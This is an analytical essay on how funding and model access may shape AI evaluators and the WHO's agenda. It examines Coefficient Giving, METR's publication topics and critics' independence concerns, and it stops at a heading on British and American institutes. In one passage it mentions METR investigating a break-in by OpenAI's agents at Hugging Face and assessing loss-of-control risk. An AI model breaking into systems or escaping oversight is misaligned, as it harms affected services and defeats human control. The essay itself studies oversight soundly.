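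One claim about this concentration is that Coefficient Giving directed $336 million to groups that evaluate Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* is the apparent source, and it does not support the claim. The article first gives $336 million as the amount that went to AI safety research since 2017, which it puts at 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. It later gives the same figure as everything Coefficient Giving distributed to all causes since 2011. It then describes a pledge by Anthropic's co-founders, which it values at $37.8 billion, as seven times the $336 million, when the pledge is more than a hundred times that amount.

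The first version is nearly right. Of the first $2.8 billion or so that Open Philanthropy gave to all causes, roughly $336 million, or 12%, went to AI safety. But that sum covers the whole field, and Coefficient Giving's own examples of its grants include scholarships, online courses and think tanks. Only part of the money can have reached organisations that test Anthropic's models or rate its conduct. The figure is also old. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026 alone, according to a hiring notice quoted in the article.

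A better estimate of its present weight would need a total for the field, which is also difficult to establish. Coefficient Giving calculates that philanthropy for climate change in 2023, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about twenty times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Adding up what each funder gives risks counting the same money twice. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest for people seeking grants, warns that its rows overlap because Coefficient Giving, for example, funds other organisations in the table.

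Coefficient Giving's influence also goes beyond the money it recommends from Good Ventures. Many of its main grantees want only a minority of their income to come from a single source. Coefficient Giving notes that this can work like a matching scheme, in which a dollar from someone else lets the grantee accept another dollar from Good Ventures. It also advises more than twenty other donors. Suppose an evaluator gets 45% of its income from Good Ventures and 30% from three people who followed Coefficient Giving's advice. The evaluator has met its target, but Coefficient Giving recommended three-quarters of its income. This is why the second step of the procedure is to find out who chose the recipient. However, Coefficient Giving also refers donors to funds it describes as independent of it, such as Longview Philanthropy's, and asks for more such competition.

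Coefficient Giving has funded tests as well as testing organisations. Its grants supported Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology, and developers or institutes now use both to examine models before release. A state institute that runs Cybench has accepted no money from Coefficient Giving and would not list it as a funder, yet one of the institute's tests exists because a philanthropy thought those skills worth measuring. Such funding may well be a public service, but it also influences the institute's agenda in a way that a list of its funders would not reveal.

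Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports these personal ties and found no evidence that they had affected a grant. It also says that no mechanism exists to prevent such ties from affecting grants, but this is only an assertion, because it does not describe Coefficient Giving's internal rules.

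### Whether a charity in between ends the influence

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that tracing money only as far as a charity misses the point. He was responding to an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, asked AI companies to admit outside evaluators and to choose ones that are "meaningfully independent". He describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up and support evaluators, and staff move between all three kinds of organisation. He doubts that passing the money through a non-profit removes the investor's influence.

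He argues by analogy that if shareholders in BP and Shell funded a charity that funded the inspectors of oil companies, few people would call the inspectors independent. He also uses a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest rules, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. In his view, independence depends partly on what the public can be expected to believe, so an evaluator cannot establish its independence just by declaring it.

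Bak-Coleman expects critics to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that some former employees of AI companies have sold theirs. He answers both by saying that he is criticising the structure, not anyone's motives. The third step of the procedure should separate the two cases. Someone who has sold all their shares no longer gains when the company does, though they may still see the world as their former colleagues do. A donor who has moved shares into a charitable vehicle gives up the personal profit, but the charity has more to spend when the company prospers, and so in time do the evaluators it supports. Bak-Coleman's criticism is much stronger in the case of charitable vehicles.

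METR does not accept money from AI companies or their employees. It says independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the research directions it finds most promising, which is a claim about its agenda as well as its accuracy. Transluce accepts gifts from employees of AI companies, publishes what share of its funding they provide, and refuses any money that would restrict what it studies or give a funder editorial control. Neither policy fully resolves the concern about funders' influence. METR's rule does not cover investors in AI companies, and disclosure lets readers discount a Transluce report but does not make Transluce freer to choose its subjects.

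Bak-Coleman's evidence has limits. He presents the connections in a network diagram, which he built with a good deal of help from AI and says is not exhaustive. He doesn't report what share of a body's income comes from each funder, so a former job can look the same in the diagram as a grant that pays for half a budget. He also says less about evaluators with wider support, although he acknowledges that there are exceptions.

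SaferAI rates AI companies on their safety practices. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is its main funder and an Anthropic researcher advises it, including on how the ratings work. Anthropic consistently comes first, but SaferAI has lowered the company's score three times, which counts against the suspicion that an investor's money buys good marks. The reductions are weak evidence about agenda bias, which would show up in the choice of the 65 criteria rather than in the marks.

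### Where the trail stops

Outsiders cannot trace an anonymous gift to its source, a problem that also affects WHO's fundraising foundation. A partly identified donor is almost as hard to check. For example, METR thanks "individuals from Jane Street", a trading firm, but without their names nobody outside can find out whether they own shares in a developer. Even full names may not help, because private investors seldom have to publish their holdings.

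Even a reader who knows every donor to a pooled fund may not know whose money reached a given evaluator. METR, for example, lists the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden among its sources. One way to handle this is to attribute a pool's grant to its donors in proportion to their contributions. If a person with a stake in an AI developer supplied 30% of a pool, 30% of the pool's grant would count as theirs. This works only where the fund publishes its contributions. It also does not measure the donor's control over the grant, since the pool's managers may have ignored that donor entirely or may fear losing them.

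The definitions used in a funding disclosure can also hide a donor's financial interest. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in June with a large block of shares and made a gift in July would not be counted in the 32%. The rule is clear and easy to apply, and Transluce may have no such donors, but the rule makes 38% a minimum for what people with a financial interest in developers supplied in 2025.

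The safest way to record this information is to give "unknown" its own column. A profile that lists 38% of funding as coming from developers' staff and 62% as unknown is accurate. Listing the 62% as independent money would treat missing information as evidence of independence and reward the bodies that disclose least.

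## Measuring whether priorities followed the money at WHO

A donor may pay for a body's work without changing it. One way to test for influence is to compare how the body spends its core money with how it spends its earmarked money, then compare both with a benchmark, such as the harm each problem causes. WHO is the best case for learning this method because it has published budgets by topic and source of funds for decades, and several researchers have already made the comparison.

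### How WHO came to depend on donations

In the 1970s, assessed contributions, the fees member states pay, supplied three-quarters of WHO's revenue. *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023) traces the decline in their share to two decisions by the World Health Assembly, where all member states vote. In the early 1980s the Assembly froze the fees except for inflation adjustments, and in 1993 it ended those adjustments, so the fees' real value began to fall. Voluntary contributions overtook them in the early 1990s. In 1996 Vaughan and colleagues asked in the title of a journal article whether WHO was "donor driven".

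WHO budgets for two years at a time. Fees supplied 25% of its programme budget in 2010–11 and 12% in 2020–21. The pandemic exaggerates the fall, because WHO received $8.0 billion for 2020–21 against an approved budget of $5.84 billion. Two years of fees, at roughly $490 million a year, were 12% of the money received but 17% of the approved budget.

In 2020–21 donors restricted 89% of their donations to specified purposes and 7% to broad themes, and left 4% unrestricted. WHO signed 1,300 agreements for voluntary contributions in 2021. Member states have since agreed to raise their fees, but the best figures for testing agenda bias come from the years when fees were frozen.

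### What each kind of money paid for in 2008–09

WHO used to call its spending from fees the regular budget and its spending from donations extra-budgetary. Extra-budgetary money is close to earmarked money, though not identical. *Who Sets the Global Health Research Agenda?* (Sridhar, 2012) gives the shares that went to three groups of health problems in 2008–09, when 77.3% of WHO's $4.2 billion budget was extra-budgetary. The last row and the last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures. Non-communicable diseases are conditions such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes.

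| Topic | Regular budget | Extra-budgetary funds | Difference | Whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 25% | 60% | 35 points | 52% |
| Non-communicable disease | 8% | 3.9% | 4.1 points | 4.8% |
| Injuries | 4.7% | 3.4% | 1.3 points | 3.7% |
| Everything else | 62.3% | 32.7% | 29.6 points | 39.4% |

A single number can summarise the gap. Let p be the share of core money that goes to a topic and q the share of earmarked money that goes to it. The index is then half the sum of the absolute differences over all the topics:

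D = ½ Σ |p − q|

D runs from 0%, when the two kinds of money go to the same topics in the same proportions, to 100%, when they have no topic in common. The sum of the differences is halved because moving a dollar from one topic to another changes two shares. At WHO the differences add up to 70 percentage points, so D is 35%. Donors would have had to move 35% of the extra-budgetary money, about $1.1 billion, between topics to match the regular budget's proportions.

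D measures how much the two splits differ but not how much money is on each side, so reporting it alone can make a trivial earmark look alarming. Multiplying D by the earmarked share of the budget gives how far the whole agenda moved from the core split. At WHO, D was 35% and the earmarked share was 77.3%, so the agenda moved by 27 percentage points. Nearly all of that was the rise in infectious disease's share of the budget from 25% to 52%. If donors with the same preferences had supplied only a tenth of the budget, the agenda would have moved by 3.5 points.

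Extra-budgetary money for infectious disease came to 46% of the whole budget, so under the binding test the earmarks were binding if member states wanted to spend less than that on it. That seems likely, because infectious disease got 25% of the regular budget, but it isn't certain. Managers may have put less of the regular budget into infectious disease because donors were already paying for it. If so, the gap between the two columns overstates the difference between what member states and donors wanted.

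WHO shows some sign of this offsetting. *AC/VC*, a commentary by the health activist network People's Health Movement, quotes later budget papers on non-communicable diseases. On average, WHO had raised only 60% of the approved budget for this work, and more than half of the money raised was flexible. Earmarked donations therefore covered less than 30% of what member states had approved, and flexible money covered part of the shortfall.

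### How the choice of categories changes the answer

Almost 30 of the 70 points come from "everything else", which covers all work outside the three named groups. Dropping that row and scaling the other shares up to total 100% lowers D from 35% to 23%. Both figures are flawed, because the higher one treats general work as if it were a rival topic and the lower one leaves out the fact that donors paid for comparatively little of it. General work is also hard to assign to topics. Iwunna and colleagues report that fees pay for 95% of the staff costs in WHO's main budget, because donations are too unpredictable, and some of those staff presumably work on donors' topics.

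Splitting topics into finer categories can raise D but never lower it. Suppose core money and earmarked money each put half of their total into infectious disease, but one pays for malaria and the other for polio. With a single category for infection the difference is zero, and with two it is 50%. A critic of donors can therefore get a bigger number by splitting topics, and a defender can get a smaller one by merging them. Fixing the categories before looking at the money, then reporting the result for both a coarse set and a fine one, would help protect against this.

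Stuckler, King and colleagues (2008), in *WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease*, used different categories. They assigned fourteen lines of WHO's budget to infectious disease, five to non-communicable disease and one to injuries. Their infectious group also includes maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions. About a third of the budget was not for any specific disease, and they assumed it was split the same way as the rest. On this basis, 61% of the regular budget went to infectious disease, 38% to non-communicable disease and 1% to injuries. For extra-budgetary funds, the shares were 91%, 8% and 1%, which makes D 30%.

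When the remainder is excluded and Sridhar's other figures are scaled up, infectious disease receives 66% of the regular budget and 89% of extra-budgetary funds, close to what Stuckler and colleagues found. The other categories match poorly. Non-communicable disease gets 21% of the regular budget on one count and 38% on the other, and injuries get 12% on one and 1% on the other. The two sources cover different budgets and categorize them differently. The tilt towards infectious disease appears in both, but I would not rely on the figures for injuries.

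*Overview of research activities associated with the World Health Organization* applied the same method to WHO's research in 2006–07 and had the same difficulty. Some departments' work corresponded to no disease, so the survey had to add a "capacity" group for them.

### Comparing both with the burden of disease

A gap between the priorities of donors and member states does not show whose were closer to what the world needed. Stuckler and colleagues used the burden of disease as their benchmark, measured in deaths and in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability.

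Non-communicable diseases caused almost half of all DALYs and injuries caused 12%, which leaves about 40% for the infectious group. If "almost half" means 48%, the regular budget differed from the burden of disease by about 21% on the same index, and extra-budgetary funds differed by about 51%. Both gave the infectious group more than its share of the burden, and the excess was much larger in the donors' extra-budgetary funds.

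Vaccines accounted for much of the skew in donor funding. Immunisation and vaccine development received $14.3 million from the regular budget and $512.4 million from extra-budgetary funds, about 36 times as much.

Stuckler and colleagues also compared two of WHO's regions. Infectious diseases caused roughly three-quarters of deaths in Africa, while non-communicable diseases caused almost three-quarters in the Western Pacific, which includes China, Australia and the Pacific islands. Yet WHO split its money in nearly the same way in both. This comparison is more persuasive than the global one because nobody has to decide how much money a given death deserves, only that spending should differ somewhat where the diseases differ. Even so, a health ministry in a richer country may not want WHO's help with heart disease, so the pattern could partly reflect what governments asked for.

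Sridhar writes that the regular budget's split roughly matched the global burden of disease. That is hard to accept when non-communicable diseases got 8% of it, or 21% if the remainder is excluded. Injuries are even clearer evidence that donors were not solely responsible. In the figures from Stuckler and colleagues, injuries received about 1% of both the regular budget and donor funding, so member states neglected them too, and donors' restrictions alone cannot explain that.

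The World Bank provides a rougher comparison. According to Sridhar, 34% of the Bank's core health budget in 2005 went to health systems, 22% to water and sanitation, 18% to injuries, 15% to infectious disease and 2% to non-communicable disease. Its trust funds for health, which grew from $95 million in 2003–04 to $2.4 billion in 2006–07, went largely to single diseases such as polio, river blindness, avian flu and tuberculosis.

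Sridhar doesn't break down the trust funds by topic, so we cannot calculate D. The Bank's largest trust fund was the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has its own board, so we can infer little from its spending about what the Bank's own staff worked on.

### Objections to the benchmark

Sridhar and Batniji (2007) argue in *Misfinancing global health* that deaths provide a baseline for such comparisons, and that departures from it "may be due to political influence". There may also be good reasons for these departures.

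Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, lists the study by Stuckler and colleagues among those that assume funding should be proportional to disease burden. Wang is writing about research budgets, but most of the objections also apply to WHO. Back and neck pain cause 3.37% of the world's DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together cause 3.8%, yet few people would fund the two pairs almost equally, because malaria and tuberculosis kill. A dollar may also prevent far more suffering from one disease than from another. And some harms are largely addressed through other budgets. For example, a transport ministry can reduce road deaths with better roads and lower speed limits, which may partly explain why WHO spends so little on injuries.

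The statistics also assign each death to one cause. If someone with HIV dies of tuberculosis, the death counts under HIV. A campaign against smoking prevents several cancers and heart disease, so it has no obvious place in a table of diseases.

Comparing spending with disease burden can also mislead for infectious diseases, as Stuckler and colleagues partly concede. The burden of SARS was zero when they wrote, yet preparing for its return was reasonable. A vaccination programme that has nearly eliminated a disease will also look overfunded, because the spending keeps the burden low.

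Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues (2026) use the benchmark more cautiously in *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*. They used a language model to sort 3.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2022 by disease and checked it against 2,060 projects that people had labelled. Non-communicable diseases caused 59.5% of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) and received 2.5% of the $332 billion that went to specific diseases. They describe this as a divergence between funding and disease burden and decline to call it misallocation.

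Non-communicable diseases received 8% of WHO's extra-budgetary funds, which is lower than their share of its regular budget but higher than their share of health aid in general. The comparison with health aid is loose because the periods and categories differ, but it suggests that donors brought their usual preferences to WHO and did not single it out for an unusual agenda.

Donors can also fund the benchmark used to judge their influence. Wang notes that the Global Burden of Disease study, the usual source of these estimates, now receives money from the Gates Foundation, one of WHO's largest donors. There is little reason to suspect bias here, since the estimates give great weight to the diseases that the foundation funds least. In any case, Stuckler and colleagues used WHO's own estimates.

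The budget that member states approve is an alternative benchmark that avoids any argument about what a death is worth. But the papers quoted by People's Health Movement show that WHO adjusts this budget in areas that interest donors less. A draft from before the adjustment would be a better benchmark, and a result that holds against both the draft and the burden of disease would be stronger evidence.

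### One donor's grants

Kennedy and Thakrar studied a single donor, the Gates Foundation. They took its grants to WHO from the foundation's website and sorted them by disease and activity. Their 2025 paper covers 640 grants made between 2000 and 2024, worth $5.5 billion. In an earlier version, they found that every grant up to 2022 was earmarked.

More than 80% of the Gates Foundation's grant money to WHO went to infectious disease, and almost 60% went to polio alone, according to the publisher's summary, BMJ Group's *Over half of Gates Foundation grants to WHO have targeted polio*. Less than 1% went to non-communicable diseases, 0.7% to strengthening health systems, and 0.2% to water and sanitation.

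The last figure also depends on how grants are categorised. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*, a report from a research centre at the University of Minnesota, mentions $58.5 million for cervical cancer and $51.8 million for work on smoking, which together make up 2% of the total. The cancer grants mostly concerned the virus HPV and vaccines, so the difference probably comes from whether they count as work on an infection.

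Polio has a much larger effect on the result. Excluding the $3.2 billion for polio lowers the share of grants for infectious diseases from 82% to about 57%, so much of the apparent preference for these diseases is a commitment to one eradication programme.

The foundation's grants to WHO resemble the rest of its giving. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, an earlier analysis, put infectious disease at more than 97% of the foundation's global health spending, so its grants to WHO were if anything more varied. The resemblance is good evidence that the foundation chose the topics. But a list of one donor's grants can't show whether WHO's priorities changed as a result, because WHO may have used its other income to compensate.

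The foundation told CIDRAP that it supplies only a small share of WHO's funding. Between 2010 and 2023 that share was 9.5%, so its grants for infectious disease amounted to roughly 8% of WHO's income, which is too little to explain the gap between donors and member states. But the reply is misleading for polio, where the foundation provided 56.5% of WHO's eradication money in 2022–23. The foundation also funds Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which itself gives money to WHO. A donor's share of the funding for each topic is usually more informative than its share of the total.

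Kennedy and Thakrar make a better argument, that the foundation does no harm by ignoring health systems if other donors pay for them, but a subject that no large donor will fund becomes a "pocket of poverty" in the budget. Finding these gaps requires adding up contributions from all donors, which is another reason not to judge a body's agenda by its most famous funder.

### Extra money or diverted money

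In 2008–09 non-communicable diseases received a smaller share of donor funds than of WHO's regular budget, but more dollars. They received 8% of the regular budget of about $960 million, or $77 million, and 3.9% of about $3.27 billion in extra-budgetary donor funds, or $127 million. Donations therefore raised spending on these diseases from $77 million to $204 million, while the diseases' share of the whole budget fell from 8% to 4.8%.

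Both descriptions are accurate, but they support different complaints. The falling share matters if people take WHO's spending as a signal of what is important, or if its leaders have limited attention. But someone who says that earmarks left WHO doing less about heart disease has to show that WHO would otherwise have had more money for it.

That could be true if member states would have raised their fees had donors not filled the gap. The timing counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because the fee freeze began in the early 1980s, about a decade before donations overtook fees. Donations may still have made the freeze easier to keep. Kennedy and Thakrar themselves hold member states mainly responsible for failing to raise fees over four decades. Budget shares also don't measure any displacement of other work.

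The pandemic is a fairly clear case of extra money, because WHO received about $2.2 billion more than its approved budget for 2020–21. Iwunna and colleagues found that none of the surplus went to the base budget, which pays for WHO's main programmes. Most went to emergencies and polio. The base programmes' share of WHO's funding therefore shrank, though the amount they received did not necessarily fall.

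### Telling influence from agreement

Donors may pay for a topic because the organisation already wanted to work on it. Member states approve a budget that has its own section for polio eradication, so it would be wrong to say the Gates Foundation imposed it on them. In 2017 the Assembly did express "great concern" about how far WHO relied on money from the polio programme, but it was worried about what would happen to WHO's staff and other assets when the programme wound down.

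Member states' statements on non-communicable diseases are therefore a useful comparison. Stuckler and colleagues counted more than 40 resolutions on them at the Assembly over recent decades, followed by a global strategy in 2007 and an action plan in 2008, but funding shifted only slightly. Member states had endorsed both causes, and donors funded only one generously. Comparing funding with these statements gives better evidence of donors' influence than comparing it with the burden of disease, because the standard is the organisation's own. The evidence isn't conclusive, since resolutions commit no money and many of the governments that voted for them also declined to fund the work.

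Political scientists have tried to separate the two explanations at UNHCR, using its finances from 1967 to 2016. They tested whether the agency spent more in countries that mattered to its major donors politically, economically or geographically, giving more weight to more influential donors. Donors' interests did affect where the money went, but UNHCR still served its global mandate fairly consistently. The damage to that mandate was limited, and it was greatest during prominent refugee crises within Europe.

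The result is a reason not to assume that an agency funded almost entirely by donations must neglect its purpose. But it only covers how money was divided between countries, and an agency could divide money fairly while donors decided what kind of work it did in each country.

A change of government in a donor country allows a sharper test, because an election can change what a donor wants without changing what patients or refugees need. If the donor then earmarks money for new topics and the organisation's work follows, need is unlikely to explain the shift. Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) describes one obstacle to using such cases. International organisations cannot restrict projects to certain nationalities or religions, and governments cannot make them tie funding to agreements on returning migrants, so far-right governments often run their more controversial projects through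 their own aid programmes. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary, for example, gave international organisations hardly any earmarked money. An organisation's accounts therefore show only the earmarks that both sides could accept, which makes donors and recipients appear to agree more than they do.

A donor's departure can also help show whether WHO shared the donor's priorities. Work that WHO did only because a donor paid for it should stop when the money does, but if the topic was also WHO's own priority, managers should use flexible money to protect it, or at least cut it less than other work that lost as much. The United States, long WHO's largest funder, announced in January 2025 that it would leave a year later, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. A researcher could now compare the programmes that lost American money and see which ones WHO chose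 to protect. The programmes it dropped would need closer study, because an organisation that has lost a fifth of its planned budget may have to abandon some of its own priorities.

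## Applying the same test to AI safety institutes and evaluators

The binding test works the same way for an AI evaluator as for a UN agency, but the data are much worse. METR became a standalone organisation only in December 2023 and, unlike WHO, does not publish its spending by topic. An outsider has to count publications instead of dollars, and the counts are small. If an evaluator publishes 25 items in three years, one item moves a topic's share by four percentage points.

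WHO's mandate covers all of health, so if a health topic gets no money there, the gap needs explaining. An evaluator, however, can reasonably specialise. SecureBio, for example, works on biological risks and can't fairly be accused of neglecting chatbot addiction. It therefore makes more sense to look for missing topics across the whole field, and to compare a single evaluator's work with its own earlier plans.

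An AI developer can also restrict an evaluator's work without funding it, by deciding which models the evaluator may use and how. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority (control over what a test measures and how) from infrastructure authority (control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs). The paper examines twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of ten state institutes in three joint tests. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model.

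The African projects that controlled their design but not their infrastructure were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, because the donor can't withdraw it at will, but they treat a developer's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. A table of topics and funders therefore needs a column for whoever supplied the access, even if they gave no money.

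### What company money does to research agendas

UN agencies get most of their money from governments, so the best evidence on corporate funding comes from other fields, especially health research. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects that the food industry sponsored. In that study, 40% of the projects dealt with lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10% dealt with highly processed food. Even if all of the projects produced accurate research, someone who read the whole set would still come away thinking more about exercise than about processed food.

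For a scoping review published in 2018, reviewers searched three databases up to September 2017 for studies in any field of whether industry sponsorship influences which questions researchers ask. They found 36, after leaving out studies that dealt only with methods, results or conclusions.

| Type of study | Number | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of research topics by sponsor | 19 | Companies favour work on products, processes or activities that someone can sell |
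| Analysis of companies' internal documents | 7 | Companies promoted topics that supported their legal and policy positions, sometimes across entire fields |
| Surveys and interviews with researchers | 10 | Researchers generally knew that sponsorship could affect their priorities |

The 19 comparisons are the closest match to the WHO test and have the same weakness. A drug company will fund research on drugs even if it never changes a scientist's mind, so a difference in topics does not show that funding changed anyone's agenda. The seven document studies are better evidence of intent, but internal documents usually become public through lawsuits, so they probably overrepresent the worst behaviour. Researchers also disagree about how far commercial ties affect universities. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies that found a skew towards private needs and others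 that found no significant skew. It criticises both groups for relying on interviews and case studies, since researchers may not notice what influences them.

AI testing may be similarly skewed towards what sells. In Curi (2026), *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complains that many evaluations take a "performance-only view". Some grew out of efforts to market new models with scores on coding and mathematics. Booz Allen evaluates AI for clients, so Syphard is also criticising its competitors.

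The method is simple. In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero sorted 121 studies of nutrition and obesity published between 2010 and 2016 by topic, recorded who paid for each and looked for an association between topic and funder. This worked because 95% of the studies disclosed their funding.

### Choosing a list of risks

For WHO, the burden of disease gave a rough idea of how much attention each problem deserved. AI safety has lists of risks but no agreed way to weight them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Evaluators can use a list to find risks that nobody is working on, but not to tell whether a risk gets twice the work it should.

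The two obvious official lists to use as a benchmark, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), both have drawbacks. The EU code covers risks such as emotional dependence only in part, so it would hide some of the gaps that an agenda test is meant to find. The international report has the UK AI Security Institute as its secretariat and a researcher from Apollo Research among its contributors, so using it to judge either body would mean using a benchmark that the body had helped to write.

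Brundage and colleagues offer a broader list with four categories:

- deliberate misuse, for example in cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, where a system pursues the wrong goal or performs unreliably
- information security, including the theft of a model or of users' data
- emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm

Three of that paper's authors work for METR, so this list isn't independent of evaluators either. But it includes topics that METR doesn't specialise in, which a list written to favour METR would probably have left out.

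### METR's publications from 2023 to 2026

METR is a convenient evaluator to test because it dates and describes its work. Its updates page has 35 posts from June 2023 to 5 November 2026. Excluding ten about METR itself, such as its hiring, funding and change of name, leaves 25. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular AI models, two of which are also among the posts. That makes 38 publications, sorted here by title and one-line description.

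| Main topic | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026, to 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Misuse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Information security | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergent social phenomena | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI speeding up AI research | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Policy, or several risks at once | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 17 | 11 |

The share on unintended behaviour rose from 50% to 65% and then to 82%. These shares include METR's model reports, which measure how well a model can act on its own, because METR does them to assess loss of control. Some other placements are debatable. For instance, a 2024 response to a proposed American reporting rule included advice on security, so reclassifying it could change one of the zeros to a one. The table has a fifth row because research that AI speeds up has no obvious place among the four categories.

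The choice of publications matters more than these details. In the posts alone, the share about unintended behaviour rises from 17% in 2023–24 to 82% in 2026. Most of METR's early model reports are missing from the posts, and adding them cuts the rise from 65 percentage points to 32. Even the longer list leaves out three of METR's big projects from 2026: a report on risks inside four AI companies, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and an investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. With those included, the 2026 share would be 11 of 14, or 79%. Each count also gives a short letter to a government agency the same weight as an audit that took months.

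Outsiders can't sort the same work by funder because METR doesn't publish the staff time spent on each project, the source of the money or any restriction on it. The only related information it publishes is whether a developer took part. Twelve of the 15 model reports are labelled "Partnership", all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. No report covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI. Access seems to affect which companies METR studies in depth, though the reports on Chinese models show that METR can work without permission once a model is public.

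Timing provides slightly more evidence. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, for work that included autonomous capabilities, monitoring systems, risk assessments and incidents. Those subjects dominate its 2026 publications. But METR was already planning to extend risk assessment across the industry in November 2025 (METR, 2025), and its first model report, from March 2023, was about autonomous capabilities. Both topics therefore predate this money. Earlier donors could still have influenced the choice of topics, or staff could have guessed correctly what the next donors would want.

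### Donors who created a focus, or donors who shared it

Like most of the best-known evaluators, METR concentrates on AI systems that act against human wishes. Some critics attribute this focus to a small circle of donors, but researchers who already feared a catastrophe may instead have found donors who agreed with them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) describes the connections between METR and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR's recent income also includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, an American research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected this money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. Several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent jobs at Coefficient Giving.

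Even if Gyges is right about all of this, the evidence fits both explanations equally well. People who share a worry tend to work together, move between each other's organisations and fund each other. Many of those involved belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a threat to humanity. Curi reports that critics have objected to some evaluators' ties to the movement and to the companies they would police. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to testing models. That reply is a decent answer to doubts about the evaluators' competence, but it doesn't address the complaint about their choice of subject, since members of a small community with the same background are likely to overlook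 the same things.

The two explanations can also both be true, because donors can change a field without changing anybody's mind. Suppose ten research groups apply for money, four that work on catastrophic risk and six that work on everyday harms such as discrimination or emotional dependence. A donor who cares about catastrophe funds all four catastrophic-risk groups and one of the others, and the remaining five close. The share of groups working on catastrophic risk has risen from 40% to 80%, yet every researcher still in the field can truthfully say that no donor influenced their work.

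The remedy depends on which of these happened. If earmarked grants drew researchers away from topics they would have preferred, core funding would let them return to those topics. If donors picked researchers who already agreed with them, core funding would change little, since the same people would carry on with the same work. Only money from donors with other concerns would help. The evidence that could distinguish the two cases is mostly in donors' files, in the applications they rejected, and in what the rejected groups did next. A major donor's departure would also be informative, as it is at WHO.

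The focus on catastrophe may still be right. A risk that could kill a great many people may well deserve most of a small field's attention, particularly if governments and universities already study discrimination.

### The charge that evaluations serve AI companies

Some campaigners who fear human extinction from AI make nearly the opposite complaint, that evaluators are too useful to the companies because they end up providing good publicity. They argue that a test that finds a dangerous ability matters only if something then stops the developer from releasing the model, and they know of no outside evaluation that has forced a company to hold one back. They also object that evaluation shifts the burden of proof. In their view, companies that say they are building something potentially lethal ought to show that it is safe, but at present they carry on until an outsider shows that it is dangerous.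 That outsider depends on the company for access, which gives it a reason to be polite about the company.

Defenders reply that the EU, California and New York now have laws on AI safety, and that evaluators helped bring them about. Legislators also find it easier to require testing when somebody already knows how to do it, and a government that wanted to act on dangerous results would need the tests and testers to be in place already. This is a persuasive argument for having evaluators, but a less persuasive defence of their agenda, because the campaigners' main question is whether companies should be building such systems at all, and no test of a finished model can answer that.

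Gyges concentrates on Anthropic and the evaluator METR. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of ongoing access an employee has, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has about 35 staff while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges also values METR's free use of companies' models at millions of dollars. It quotes METR's disclosure that some METR staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

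The comparison with a bank supervisor is poor because METR lacks a supervisor's legal powers. The free model use is a more serious concern, since METR relies on it for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. However, in January 2025, when its main work with companies was testing models before release, METR published an article arguing that such testing is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. This is some evidence that METR had not shaped its views to please developers.

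### How Britain and the United States changed their institutes' remits

The British and American institutes get most of their money as core funding, yet their governments rewrote both remits in 2025.

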